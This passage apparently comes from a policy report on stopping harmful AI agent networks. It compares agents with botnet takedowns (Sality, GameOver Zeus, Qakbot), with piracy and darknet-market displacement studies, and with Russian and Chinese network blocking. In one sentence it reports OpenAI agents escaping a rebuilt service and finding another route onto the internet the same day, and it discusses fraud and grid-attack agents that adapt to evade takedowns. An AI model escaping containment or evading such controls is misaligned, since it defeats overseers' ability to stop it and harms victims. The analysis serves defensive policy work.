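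Something similar may have happened the year before. After American authorities took down a botnet called RapperBot, Lumen saw the number of bots contacting Aisuru's servers rise within days from about 50,000 to almost 200,000 a day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Aisuru took over devices RapperBot had lost.

### How defenders cut off Sality

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files over networks or on removable drives. It later became a peer-to-peer botnet, whose only function was to install other malware. For the last eight years, that malware was mostly EggJagger. When a victim copies a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, EggJagger replaces it with one of the operator's. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000.

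CrowdStrike, an American security company, led the technical work of the takedown on 31 August 2026. Every Sality bot kept a limited list of super peers, infected machines that others could reach directly from the internet, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Super peers that answered gained reputation, and the bot eventually dropped those that didn't. Bots never checked who was answering, so they would accept any reachable machine that replied in the right format, including one that belonged to CrowdStrike.

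The operation had four parts:

1. CrowdStrike made the bots drop the real super peers from their lists.
2. It put the addresses of its own sinkhole computers in the gaps.
3. Most infected machines were behind firewalls or home routers, where CrowdStrike could not contact them. These lost their lists when they next contacted a sinkhole themselves.
4. Police in several countries took down the web addresses from which bots downloaded new malware.

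The super peers were the hubs of the network, so CrowdStrike dealt with them first. More than 15,000 machines lost contact with the operator. CrowdStrike says he could not have repaired the protocol, because a new version of the malware would have competed with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet instead of upgrading it.

So a network with no central server can be stopped, but Sality was past its peak when it was stopped. Europol, the European Union's police agency, says the botnet had more than a million infected machines at its peak (Muncaster, 2026, *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*). By August 2026 it had already lost about 98% of them, presumably because people had cleaned or replaced old computers. It still worked, which fits the network formula.

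News reports also say Sality infected 11 million devices, but that figure is Europol's count of unique internet addresses over two decades. The number of devices can differ because a device can change its address many times and several devices can share one. Sophos reports that researchers who sinkholed the Kelihos botnet in 2012 at first saw more bots than addresses because some bots shared a connection.

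CrowdStrike told reporters that Sality cannot recover (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). This may be true of the old network, since its bots no longer have any address that leads to the operator. But CrowdStrike sells security services and was describing its own success a day after the operation. Police announced no arrests. It was unclear whether the operator would build a replacement (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

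### GameOver Zeus and Kelihos

Defenders had used the same basic technique against GameOver Zeus in 2014. Bots in that network that lost their peers could calculate a list of web domains and try each one until they found the operator. Researchers worked out the calculation, produced the lists themselves and sinkholed the domains. According to CrowdStrike, the defenders also spread a controlled list of peers through the network, which kept the operators from adding new peers.

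The defenders had to take both steps at the same time as they acted against the operators' own servers, or the operators could have retaken control within hours. If the defenders had poisoned the peer lists but missed the domains, the bots would have reconnected to the operators. Many peer-to-peer networks have a central fallback like these domains, because a machine that has lost all its peers needs somewhere to reconnect. The fallback gives defenders something to seize, but it is also another route they have to close.

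Kelihos shows why the operator matters, since an operator cut off from one network still has the knowledge and motive to build another. Defenders sinkholed Kelihos in March 2012, but a botnet of the same name was again operating around the world in 2017. That year, police arrested the Russian Pyotr Levashov while defenders sinkholed the network again. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies him as the main person behind Kelihos and two earlier botnets, Waledac and Storm.

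### Time, skill, legal authority and cleanup

Stopping a peer-to-peer botnet takes much longer than suspending a hosted model. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks. Botnets with central servers can be stopped faster. About six months passed between Lumen noticing Aisuru's rapid growth in September 2025 and the seizures the following March. That would still be far too slow against an attack like the Hugging Face one, which took a few days.

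Much of the delay comes from the skill a takeover requires. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, a co-author of Rossow's in 2013, told Reuters that Sality was the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out. Researchers had to work out from the malware how bots chose and dropped their peers. What they learned then applied to every bot, because all the bots ran the same protocol. Researchers would have to do more of this work for a network of many different programs.

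Defenders also need permission, usually in several countries. For Sality, American agencies seized domains in the United States while police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains in Europe. Courts can authorise quite intrusive measures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes one operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, whose operators tried and failed to prevent it. Courts and police can reach infected devices and rented servers more easily than they can reach an operator in Russia, where CrowdStrike believes Sality's operator is.

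Cutting off the orders also doesn't remove the malware. CrowdStrike warns that whatever Sality had already installed remains active. EggJagger doesn't need a new order for each theft, so it can presumably keep redirecting payments on any machine that nobody has cleaned. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organization, is working with internet providers to find and warn the owners of infected machines.

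The FBI went further with Qakbot, a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers. KEYT reported that the FBI redirected the bots to its own servers, which instructed them to download a program that uninstalled the malware. The program removed only malware that Qakbot's operators had installed. The same approach probably would not have worked on Sality, because its bots check files for the operator's digital signature. CrowdStrike could pose as a peer but could not forge that signature.

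Even after the 2023 takedown, Qakbot's alleged leader kept supplying malware to criminal gangs by other methods, according to an FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's later announcement of charges against him.

### Where agents resemble botnets and where they differ

A peer-to-peer agent network would have some of the same weaknesses as a botnet. Its members need a way to find each other, and a newcomer must get a first address from somewhere. If a few members become hubs, defenders can concentrate on those. An open network also has to accept strangers, some of whom may be investigators.

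Poisoning the peer lists might be harder, however. It worked against Sality because the bots never checked each other's identity, whereas the Agent Network Protocol is designed to give each agent an identity that others can check. Investigators could still join such a network under their own identities, but they would find it harder to impersonate a peer that other agents already trusted.

Botnets and agent networks differ most in what happens after the links are gone. A bot mostly waits for orders, so isolating it stops it from starting anything new. An agent already has a goal and can plan its own next step for as long as its harness can reach a model. In the invoice fraud, an agent that lost all its peers would have to do without its translator, but it could go on writing and sending invoices. Defenders can therefore use the formula for breaking up a network to work out when agents can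 no longer work together, but not when they will stop.

Agents may also adapt. Sality's bots followed the same rules for 20 years, which gave researchers plenty of time to study them. When OpenAI rebuilt the service through which its agents had escaped in July, the agents found another way onto the internet the same day. A takedown that relied on one flaw in how agents choose their peers might work only until they noticed and tried something else.

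However, agents need much more computing power than bots. A hijacked television box can flood a website but can't run a capable AI model, so agents could use the millions of cheap devices behind Aisuru and KimWolf for little except relaying traffic. An agent network that relied on open-weight models would need expensive machines, which are less common, and somebody would notice the cost of running them.

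The owners of those machines could be less helpful, though. Most people whose computer is part of a botnet want to remove the malware once they hear about it, so a warning from Shadowserver can be enough. But a fraudster who runs an agent at home knows what it is doing and wants it to continue.

Finally, botnets have no honest users, so CrowdStrike could isolate every Sality bot at once without cutting anyone off from a service they wanted. A peer-to-peer agent network would probably also carry ordinary business, such as that of the translator in the fraud example, who may have dozens of lawful customers. Breaking up the whole network would harm these lawful users, so defenders would have to identify the harmful agents and isolate only those.

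## Whether takedowns reduce harm or move it: file sharing and darknet markets

When American authorities took down the RapperBot botnet, a rival botnet, Aisuru, may have taken over many of its devices. Criminologists call it displacement when an activity moves to another place or service after a takedown, with no lasting fall in the total. File sharing and online drug markets are good places to study displacement because courts and police have been closing such services for 25 years, and researchers can count much of what happens afterwards.

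### How researchers measure displacement

Suppose police close a drug market that handles 1,000 sales a week, and weekly sales at the remaining markets rise from 2,000 to 2,700. If those markets were already growing and would have reached 2,100 anyway, the closure moved 600 sales to them and 400 disappeared. Displacement is then 60%:

displacement = (actual sales elsewhere − expected sales elsewhere) / sales lost at the closed market

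The hard part of measuring a takedown's effect is estimating what would have happened without it, because nobody can observe that. Researchers either extend the trend from before the takedown or compare people it affected a lot with people it barely affected.

Researchers also look at sellers, prices and newcomers. If a seller reappears elsewhere under the same name, the trade has clearly moved, but this method misses anyone who took a new name. Prices should rise if a takedown makes selling riskier, since sellers will want more money for the risk. Newcomers can replace sellers who quit. If 20 sellers retire and 20 strangers take over their customers, no seller has moved but just as many drugs are on sale. Total trade is therefore the most useful figure for judging harm.

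### From Napster to BitTorrent

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music directly from each other's computers, but the company's servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a US court ordered Napster to keep their songs off the service. Napster couldn't do so completely and went offline that July. Without the index, users couldn't find each other's files, so the whole service stopped at once.

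Grokster's designers avoided a central index, so users' computers handled the searches and the company mainly supplied the program. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company that distributes a product in order to promote copyright infringement is liable for the infringement its users commit with it. Grokster stopped distributing its program that November, but the copies people had already installed could still find files without the company.

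Next, in October 2010, a US court ordered the company behind LimeWire to disable the program's search and file-sharing functions. But LimeWire ran on Gnutella, an open network that other programs could also use, so users could switch to one of those. Within weeks, somebody had also released an unofficial version of LimeWire that no longer depended on the company.

BitTorrent users download pieces of a film from each other, but first they need a small file or link that identifies it, usually from a search site such as The Pirate Bay. A Swedish court convicted four men over The Pirate Bay in 2009, but the site stayed up. Film and music companies then turned to internet providers, and in April 2012 a British court ordered major providers to block the site.

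| Service | What users depended on | Who had to act | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | The company's index | The company | Rival services |
| Grokster | A program | The software company | Copies already installed |
| LimeWire | A program on an open network | The software company | Other programs on the same network |
| BitTorrent, through The Pirate Bay | A search site | British internet providers | The site itself, the files, and other search sites |

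Napster was the only one of the four that a single order could stop completely, and file sharing continued after it shut down. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that worldwide revenue from recorded music halved in the ten years after Napster appeared. Most of the research it reviews attributes part of such losses to piracy. Music revenue began to grow again in the mid-2010s, when many people started paying for streaming.

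### Blocking one site and blocking many

Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking in the United Kingdom: The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 video piracy sites in November 2013, and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks stopped customers of six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, from reaching the sites in the usual way, but removed no films from the internet. Customers could get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

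The data came from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, so they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, whom the blocks barely affected. If the two groups' habits were changing in parallel before the blocks and the heavy users' habits changed more afterwards, the blocks probably caused the difference.

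| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Fall in visits to blocked sites | 80–95% | 80–90% | 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | More to BitTorrent sites | Fewer to file-hosting sites, no fall at BitTorrent sites | Fewer |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting rise | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

Blocking one site sent people to its rivals, while blocking many sent some of them to legal services. Danaher and colleagues think this is because someone who loses one site usually knows another, but someone who loses all the familiar ones has to find a new site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware. The 2013 results offer some support, because visits fell only at the file-hosting sites, which people had been finding through search sites that were now blocked. If the blocks had mainly frightened people, visits to the other kind of pirate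 site should have fallen too.

These results need some caution because each study covers only the three months after the blocks, and the effect may have faded as people found new sites. The 2014 study followed 24,620 individuals, but for the earlier rounds the company supplying the browsing data released only averages for ten groups of users. The research centre also receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, although the researchers say they worked without its oversight.

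It is also unclear how much piracy fell overall. Smith's *Website Blocking Revisited* gave an early estimate that the 2014 blocks cut total piracy by 22% among affected users. The 2020 article, which he co-wrote, makes no claim about how much visits to other pirate sites fell, because heavy users were already cutting down before the blocks.

Even the single block in 2012 may have reduced piracy rather than only moving it to other sites. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay went from 231 visits a month to 12, while their visits to other BitTorrent sites rose from 80 to 103, so the recorded increase replaced only about a tenth of the lost visits. Piracy may have fallen much less than visits did, because a person can download several films in one visit and the count may have missed copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses.

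Other studies suggest that a takedown's effect depends on whether it removes the files themselves. Megaupload stored over 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. When authorities closed it in 2012, links to its files across the web stopped working, and digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. The German site Kino.to only collected links to files held elsewhere. After it closed, new link sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase. Replacing a list of links takes far less storage, time and money than replacing the files.

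### The part legal streaming played

Some of the difference between blocking one site in 2012 and blocking 53 in 2014 may also come from the legal alternatives people could switch to. Netflix had arrived in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the first block. By 2014 many more people knew of a cheap, legal way to watch films at home.

Legal viewing was also growing for reasons other than the blocks. Among people who had hardly used the 53 sites, visits to paid streaming sites rose from 1.5 a month before November 2014 to 2.2 afterwards, and the blocks can't explain much of that rise. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the blocks brought streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers, while Netflix alone gained 1.9 million in Britain in a year. Blocking seems to have slightly increased legal viewing among people who already had good legal alternatives.

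### Operation Onymous

A darknet market is a website for illegal goods, mostly drugs, that people reach through Tor, a network that hides where servers are. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency and rate sellers, as on eBay. The first, Silk Road, opened in 2011, and American police closed it in October 2013. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several of its successors at once in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people.

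Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets from January 2014 to March 2015. Police closed three of them (Cloud-Nine, Hydra and Silk Road 2) and left Agora and Evolution running. The researchers used copies of the markets' pages saved most weeks. They counted customer reviews as a stand-in for sales and treated a seller as active in any week with at least one review.

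Very few sellers were observed moving to the two surviving markets, Agora and Evolution. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on one of these two after four weeks, and 8% after twelve weeks. Sales on the surviving markets fell, a quarter of their existing sellers were inactive in the first four weeks, and fewer new sellers signed up. So the operation at first discouraged people whose own market was still open, whereas displacement would have increased trade there.

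Sales fell for about nine weeks, until the end of December, and then climbed well past their old level. The number of active sellers had nearly recovered by March. Prices hardly changed, which suggests that the sellers who stayed did not think their risk had risen enough to charge more. Within a few months the whole trade was larger than before, so anyone who looked only at the 8% would wrongly conclude that the police had driven most of the sellers out of business.

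Some of the missing 92% had probably changed their names, and others may have moved to smaller markets or gone back to selling in person. New sellers could also have replaced them. The saved pages were incomplete. The markets had also been growing quickly before the operation, so sales might have grown even more without it.

Markets also close without police involvement. In March 2015 Evolution's administrators disappeared with their customers' money, which is known as an exit scam. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked seller names across 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. It found that the trade lost more sellers after this theft, at least at first, than after Operation Onymous, a police operation across 17 countries. The number of names fell by 910 after Evolution closed and by 627 after Onymous.

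### When the police ran the market

In July 2017 the FBI shut AlphaBay, then the largest darknet market, without announcing it. Many of its users assumed its operators had run off with their money and moved to a smaller market called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and switched off the encryption of private messages so that they could read buyers' addresses. They then closed the site and announced what they had done. Police called the two closures Operation Bayonet.

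According to Europol figures in IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), the police watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. At that rate, about 27,000 deals took place while the police controlled the site. Letting these sales go ahead is a drawback of the method, although many of the buyers would presumably have found their drugs on another market.

van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at where the sellers went next. They took all 220 sellers who joined the forum of Dream Market, the new market leader, in July and August 2017, and searched for each one's history on other markets. They matched usernames and PGP keys (PGP is an encryption system in which a seller can use a private key to prove that a message is genuine).

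About half of the 220 sellers had previously sold on AlphaBay, 2% on Hansa and 8% on both. The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but its chart and its count of 131 traceable sellers fit 50% better. The remaining 40% had no traceable history. Arrivals from AlphaBay came mostly in the first weeks and levelled off in late July, while the number of sellers without a traceable history kept rising after the Hansa announcement.

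Van Wegberg and Verburgh take this as a sign that the operation frightened established sellers into abandoning their identities. A few sellers had clearly tried to and failed, for example by registering a new key with an old email address. But some of the 40% may have been beginners. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of the newcomers would have come from it even if nobody had hidden their identity. Two-thirds of the sellers the researchers could trace had changed neither their name nor their key.

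Many buyers and sellers did move to other markets. Dream Market's forum had been gaining about 20 users a day, and from July it gained more than 60 a day. IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reports that listings on TradeRoute, another market, rose about 19%, from 14,914 to 17,816, and that two others grew by more than 20%. Listings on a weapons market fell by 38%, perhaps because its sellers were more afraid of the police.

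### Why damage to trust can last longer

A market's administrators can rent a new server in a day, but a seller needs months to build a reputation because it depends on hundreds of reviews from customers who got what they ordered. A seller who drops an old name for fear of the police loses those reviews and has to compete with every beginner and swindler on the site.

Hansa also gave people a reason to doubt markets that police had never touched. After an ordinary seizure, users know that the closed site is unsafe and the others are still open, but after Hansa, police might be secretly running any market that seemed to work normally. Buyers can't check this themselves, and they can't rely on an administrator's assurance, since police could write the same message.

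How long the fear lasts is less certain, because Van Wegberg and Verburgh's data end about six weeks after the announcement. A more recent case shows that sellers have also found a way to protect their reputations when they lose a market.

### Archetyp and its successor

Archetyp was one of the longest-running darknet drug markets when police from several European countries closed it in June 2025. Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025) reports about 3,200 sellers, more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in drug sales over five years. About 300 officers arrested the administrator in Spain and seven other people, and seized assets worth €7.8 million.

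Fares reports in *An archetypal drug market* that the sellers regrouped within hours, meeting on a forum called Dread and moving to other markets, at first mainly Abacus and TorZon. Archetyp had encouraged arriving sellers to post a message signed with the PGP key from their previous market, so that old customers could verify who they were. Its sellers could now do the same elsewhere. This helps only sellers willing to keep their old identity, so it doesn't help those who think the police have linked that identity to their real name.

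TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* reports that Abacus had its best month that June, with sales of $6.3 million. Late in the month, users started having trouble withdrawing their money. Daily deposits fell from an average of $230,000 to $13,000, and in early July the site vanished. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, thinks the administrators probably ran off with the money because the extra customers had made Abacus an obvious next target. It can't rule out that police secretly seized the site.

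The takedown probably did some indirect damage, since sellers and buyers who fled to Abacus may have lost money there and had to move again. TRM Labs says that years of pressure have pushed Western users towards sellers' own shops and messaging apps such as Telegram, and have left new markets mostly small and badly built. The number of new markets fell by 42% in 2024.

But drug sales in cryptocurrency grew by more than 19% that year, to almost $2.4 billion. Russian-language markets, which multiplied after police closed a giant one called Hydra in 2022 (unrelated to the Hydra of 2014), took more than 97% of darknet drug revenue. Police can badly disrupt Western markets without much effect on total sales worldwide.

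TRM Labs favours arresting sellers instead, because a seller in prison can't move to another market. Fares would target whatever lets people regroup, including forums like Dread, signed identity proofs and the shared software used to build new markets. An arrest is certain to remove a particular seller, but police would have to make a great many to remove 3,200. Closing Dread would affect all of them at once, though the forum could move elsewhere like any other site.

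### The banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied spam to look for the part of an illegal business that is hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from about three months of spam and traced the domain names and servers behind the shops it advertised, which sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed orders to see which banks took the money.

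The shops used many domain sellers and hosting companies and could replace either cheaply. But just three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the advertised goods in the study. A shop that lost its bank would have to persuade another to take it on despite the risk, which could take days or weeks. The researchers therefore suggested that customers' card issuers refuse these payments.

*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012), a later study by some of the same researchers, followed brand owners who placed test orders and reported the sellers' bank accounts to the card networks. Many sellers lost the ability to take card payments, and some gave up. Removing the spammers' domain names had never done as much damage, because a replacement cost only a few dollars and took a few minutes to set up.

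The three banks mattered because ordinary customers wanted to pay by card. Darknet buyers are willing to learn to use cryptocurrency, and nearly half of the darknet markets that opened in 2024 accepted only Monero, a currency designed to be hard to trace. People who buy from spam are probably less patient, so a seller who asked them for Monero would lose most of them.

### Agents that don't need customers

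All of these businesses have to let strangers find them. A drug market can't hide completely from the police without also hiding from its buyers, so an officer can join it by posing as a buyer. An AI agent that sells something illegal would have the same problem. But the invoice fraudster's agent finds its own victims, who never chose to deal with it, so it has no customers whom police could drive away by damaging its reputation.

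The agent may still need other agents. If it hires a translator on an open network, it has to trust that the translator is what it claims to be, and police could run such a service much as they ran Hansa. They would see the invoices, and perhaps the victims' names, before the agent sent any to victims. This would work less well against an agent whose model could translate well enough on its own.

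The blocking studies may transfer poorly to AI agents for different reasons. Blocking 53 sites probably worked because people found it tedious to look for others, but tedium wouldn't stop an agent from trying hundreds of addresses. British film fans could also switch to legal services such as Netflix. A fraudster has no legal alternative, though making fraud more troublesome might still lead him to give up.

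A harmful agent may not need payment. Three banks could have stopped most of the spam trade, but they could not stop somebody who wants to damage a power grid and already has the computers to run the agent. But a takedown that delays such an attack by only a week is still valuable if the grid's operators use the week to fix the flaw the agent would exploit.

The drug studies suggest what to count when judging whether a takedown reduced fraud. Agents can change names and keys more easily than drug sellers can, so police who closed 1,000 accounts and saw few of the same names again would learn very little. They would learn more by asking banks how much businesses lost to fake invoices in the following months and comparing that with what the earlier trend predicted.

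## What it costs to block a network from outside: Telegram, China and Tor

Police can close a drug market if they can reach its servers or the people who run it. When both are abroad and the operator refuses to cooperate, a government can still order domestic internet providers to block the traffic. Russia has tried this twice against the messaging app Telegram, and China filters much of the traffic that crosses its border. Such filters miss some of what they are meant to stop and cause collateral blocking, the loss of lawful services when a state blocks a harmful or banned one.

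### Six ways to block a service

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the numerical address of the machine it is going to. People use names such as example.com instead, and a lookup system turns each name into an address. A state can interfere with the lookup, the address or the packets in between. These are the main methods, from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Method | How it works | What it misses | What else it can break |
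|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the app from stores | Apple or Google stops offering it in that country | Copies already on phones | Little |
| Tampering with name lookup | The lookup system returns no address, or a false one | Apps that already know the address | Other services under the same name |
| Inspecting traffic | Equipment at the provider drops connections that match a pattern | Banned traffic that looks ordinary | Lawful traffic that looks similar |
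| Slowing traffic | The same equipment delays the matching connections | Text messages, which need little data | The same lawful traffic, less severely |
| Blocking addresses | Providers drop everything sent to listed addresses | Servers that move to new addresses | Every other service at those addresses |
| Cutting the connection | Providers switch off internet access in an area | People with another way to connect | Everything online |

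A state can't use the first method alone, because it needs the app store's agreement. Apple and Google refused when Russia asked them to remove Telegram in 2018.

Russia has used the second method widely. Russian internet providers must use a national lookup system, and in February 2026 the names of at least 13 services, including YouTube and WhatsApp, disappeared from it, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. Russia has also used a milder version of the last method. BeInCrypto (2026) reports that authorities in 83 Russian regions have shut off mobile internet at least once since May 2025, usually leaving only approved sites available.

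### Russia's first attempt, 2018 to 2020

The FSB, Russia's security service, demanded keys that would let it read Telegram users' messages. Telegram refused, and on 13 April 2018 a Moscow court allowed the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to block the service. The blocking began three days later.

Roskomnadzor relied mainly on blocking addresses. Telegram was sending its traffic through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where it shared ranges of addresses with many unrelated companies. The regulator blocked more than 19 million addresses, or about 0.4% of all possible IPv4 addresses. Shops, bank websites and Mastercard's online security checks stopped working, and so did TamTam, a Russian messaging app. Telegram was hardly affected because it could easily move to a new address, and each block also cut off Russian access to whatever else was at the old one.

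By April 2020 the government was using the banned app to publish information about COVID-19. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban that June after Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, agreed to help fight terrorism and extremism. Observers at the time took the decision as an admission that Russia lacked the technical means to block the app, according to Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026).

### Filtering equipment that the regulator controls

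A 2019 law gave Roskomnadzor a better method. From 2020, providers had to install filtering boxes, known by the Russian initials TSPU, which the regulator manages centrally. All major Russian providers now have them on their networks. According to Mediazona, the boxes can target particular types of traffic, so Roskomnadzor no longer has to block everything at an address.

Russia used them against Telegram in stages. It degraded voice calls in August 2025 and began slowing the whole app in February 2026, so that photos and videos loaded badly or not at all. Many providers then started blocking Telegram outright around 20 March. *Russia blocked Telegram* (Xynou, 2026) bases that date on tests across 547 Russian networks by OONI, whose volunteers check which services they can reach. By the morning of 10 April, 95% of the tests showed signs of blocking (Meduza's *Telegram blocking rate in Russia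 reaches 95%* (2026)). Telegram had kept working when Russia blocked 19 million addresses, but it was now unreachable on most networks without a VPN.

Газета.Ru reported on 6 April 2026 that Telegram was blocked in practice, although nobody had confirmed a legal decision to block it (*Роскомнадзор заявил о «кратном росте» кибератак. С чем они связаны?*, 2026). In July the FSB charged Durov in his absence with assisting terrorism (Коммерсантъ, *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом*, 2026). In the autumn Коммерсантъ still described Telegram's status as uncertain. The competition authority had said it would not begin penalising advertising on the app before the end of 2026 (Коммерсантъ, *Посты приняли*, 2026).

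### How many Russians still use it

Durov said on 4 April that 65 million Russians were still opening Telegram every day through VPNs. Centrum.cz's *Kreml odstřihl vlastní vojáky od Telegramu* points out that nobody independent has verified this figure, that Durov has a stake in it, and that he gave it six days before the blocking peaked.

The research company Mediascope counted 93.7 million people who used Telegram at least once in December 2025 (Коммерсантъ, *Трафик невиновный*, 2026). In June 2026 the government-backed app Max reached 86.2 million monthly users and overtook Telegram (Проскура, *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*, 2026). Telegram must therefore have lost at least 7.5 million monthly users, or 8%, and possibly many more.

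Another company, Digital Budget, found the opposite. It estimates that Telegram's monthly users on Android phones rose from 91 million in September 2025 to 114 million a year later, while WhatsApp's fell by 30% (CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026)). The Telegram figure is hard to believe. Mediascope's percentages imply a population of about 123 million, and 114 million would be 93% of that, before counting iPhone users. Digital Budget may be counting some people more than once.

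Both companies count a person who manages to open the app once a month the same as a person who uses it all day. Traffic should be a more informative measure, but people in the industry disagree about that too. The president of the telecoms company Rostelecom said that monthly Telegram traffic per customer at its mobile operator T2 had fallen from 500 megabytes in February to 50 in late March. Others told Kommersant that the true fall was between 10% and 18%, and one suggested that T2's customers had switched to methods that hide Telegram traffic from the operator.

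OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research centre, cites data from the newspaper Novaya Gazeta showing that pro-government Telegram channels lost about 40% of their views in the second half of March. Opposition channels lost only 17%, because more of their readers already had VPNs. The block worked best on people with no strong reason to get around it, and the operator of a harmful agent would have a very strong reason.

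### What the second block broke

On 3 April 2026, payments failed across much of Russia. Durov blamed the campaign against VPNs, and Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) reports that overloaded filtering systems may have been the cause. The claim rests on Durov and unnamed industry sources. But later reports describe similar trouble, including in Novosibirsk, where people could not open the app of Russia's largest bank and card payments failed at terminals (bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* (2026)).

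Russia also began interfering with content delivery networks, which store copies of many companies' websites close to their users, and this disrupted other providers' services. Xynou describes a block that interrupts a download after about 16 to 20 kilobytes, which is too little to load most web pages, and makes many unrelated services unusable. In late November, researchers were still trying to work out how a similar mechanism on the mobile network MTS decides when to cut a transfer short (Antipov (2026), in *Интернет по чайной ложке. В сети МТС обнаружили странный механизм блокировки*).

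The government deliberately added to the damage by having more than 20 Russian websites, including the main portal for public services, restrict visitors who had a VPN switched on. In a business association's survey, 85% of companies called the effects of the internet restrictions "critical" or "significant". Russian troops in Ukraine also lost a tool they relied on to communicate. OSW expects none of this to change Vladimir Putin's mind, because he puts the security of his government ahead of the economy.

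Better equipment did not end collateral blocking. In 2018 Russia broke unrelated services without stopping Telegram. In 2026 it made Telegram unreachable on most networks but still broke unrelated services, partly because it was now also attacking VPNs, which businesses use for ordinary work.

### More equipment and fewer providers

When a filter can't identify banned traffic with certainty, a regulator who loosens its matching rules will block more banned traffic but also more legitimate traffic. Better equipment can let less banned traffic through and block less legitimate traffic by distinguishing between similar kinds of traffic.

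A shortage of filtering equipment makes both problems worse. Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) quotes a telecoms source who says that the filtering boxes can't always handle the traffic, and that blocked sites then become reachable for a while. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the same shortage also caused the bank outages.

Russia has responded by doubling its traffic-filtering budget for the next three years, according to CNews' *На оборудование для блокировок интернета денег не пожалели. Бюджет увеличен вдвое* (2026). Topwar.ru's *Пир во время чумы или На что с толком потратить миллиард долларов?*, an opinion piece hostile to the spending, puts the wider programme at almost 84 billion roubles by 2030 and says one aim is to block VPN services with up to 96% effectiveness.

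The government also wants to supervise fewer companies. Its plan for stricter licences would probably eliminate small and medium-sized providers, which have about 30% of the broadband market. OSW expects that to leave five large companies under full state control. Blocks would then have fewer gaps, because users can get around a block through any provider that filters badly. But customers would pay more for worse service, and an association of small providers warns that some remote areas could lose access because the large companies find them unprofitable.

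### How the Great Firewall picks out traffic

Some programs encrypt every byte they send so that no recognisable pattern remains. In November 2021, China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, began blocking this kind of traffic in real time. In their 2023 study, *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out how it did this by sending test data from rented servers in Beijing to others in San Francisco and recording which connections failed.

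They found that the firewall looks at the first packet of data in a connection and lets it through if it resembles a common protocol, contains enough readable text, or doesn't look statistically random. It blocks everything else. The exempt protocols include HTTP, which carries unencrypted web pages, and TLS, which carries encrypted ones.

Some lawful programs also send data that looks random. To estimate how often the rules would catch them, the researchers applied the same rules, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules flagged 9.7 million, about 0.6%. Some of these could have been the kind of traffic China wants to stop, but many began with the same few bytes, which suggests they came from ordinary programs.

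An error rate of 0.6% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare the banned traffic is. If a fraction *p* of connections is banned, and the filter catches a fraction *t* of those and wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of blocked connections that really were banned is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a filter catches every banned connection but also blocks 0.6% of lawful ones. If one connection in a thousand is banned, then in a million connections the filter blocks 1,000 banned ones and 5,994 lawful ones, so only 14% of the connections it blocks are banned. If one connection in ten is banned, that share rises to 95% with the same filter.

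China therefore applied the filter only to ranges of addresses where banned traffic was likely to be common, mostly at data centres where anybody can rent a server. Of the 5.5 million addresses that Wu and colleagues could classify, 98% were unaffected. These included large content delivery networks such as Akamai and Cloudflare, whereas Russia has been breaking connections to such networks.

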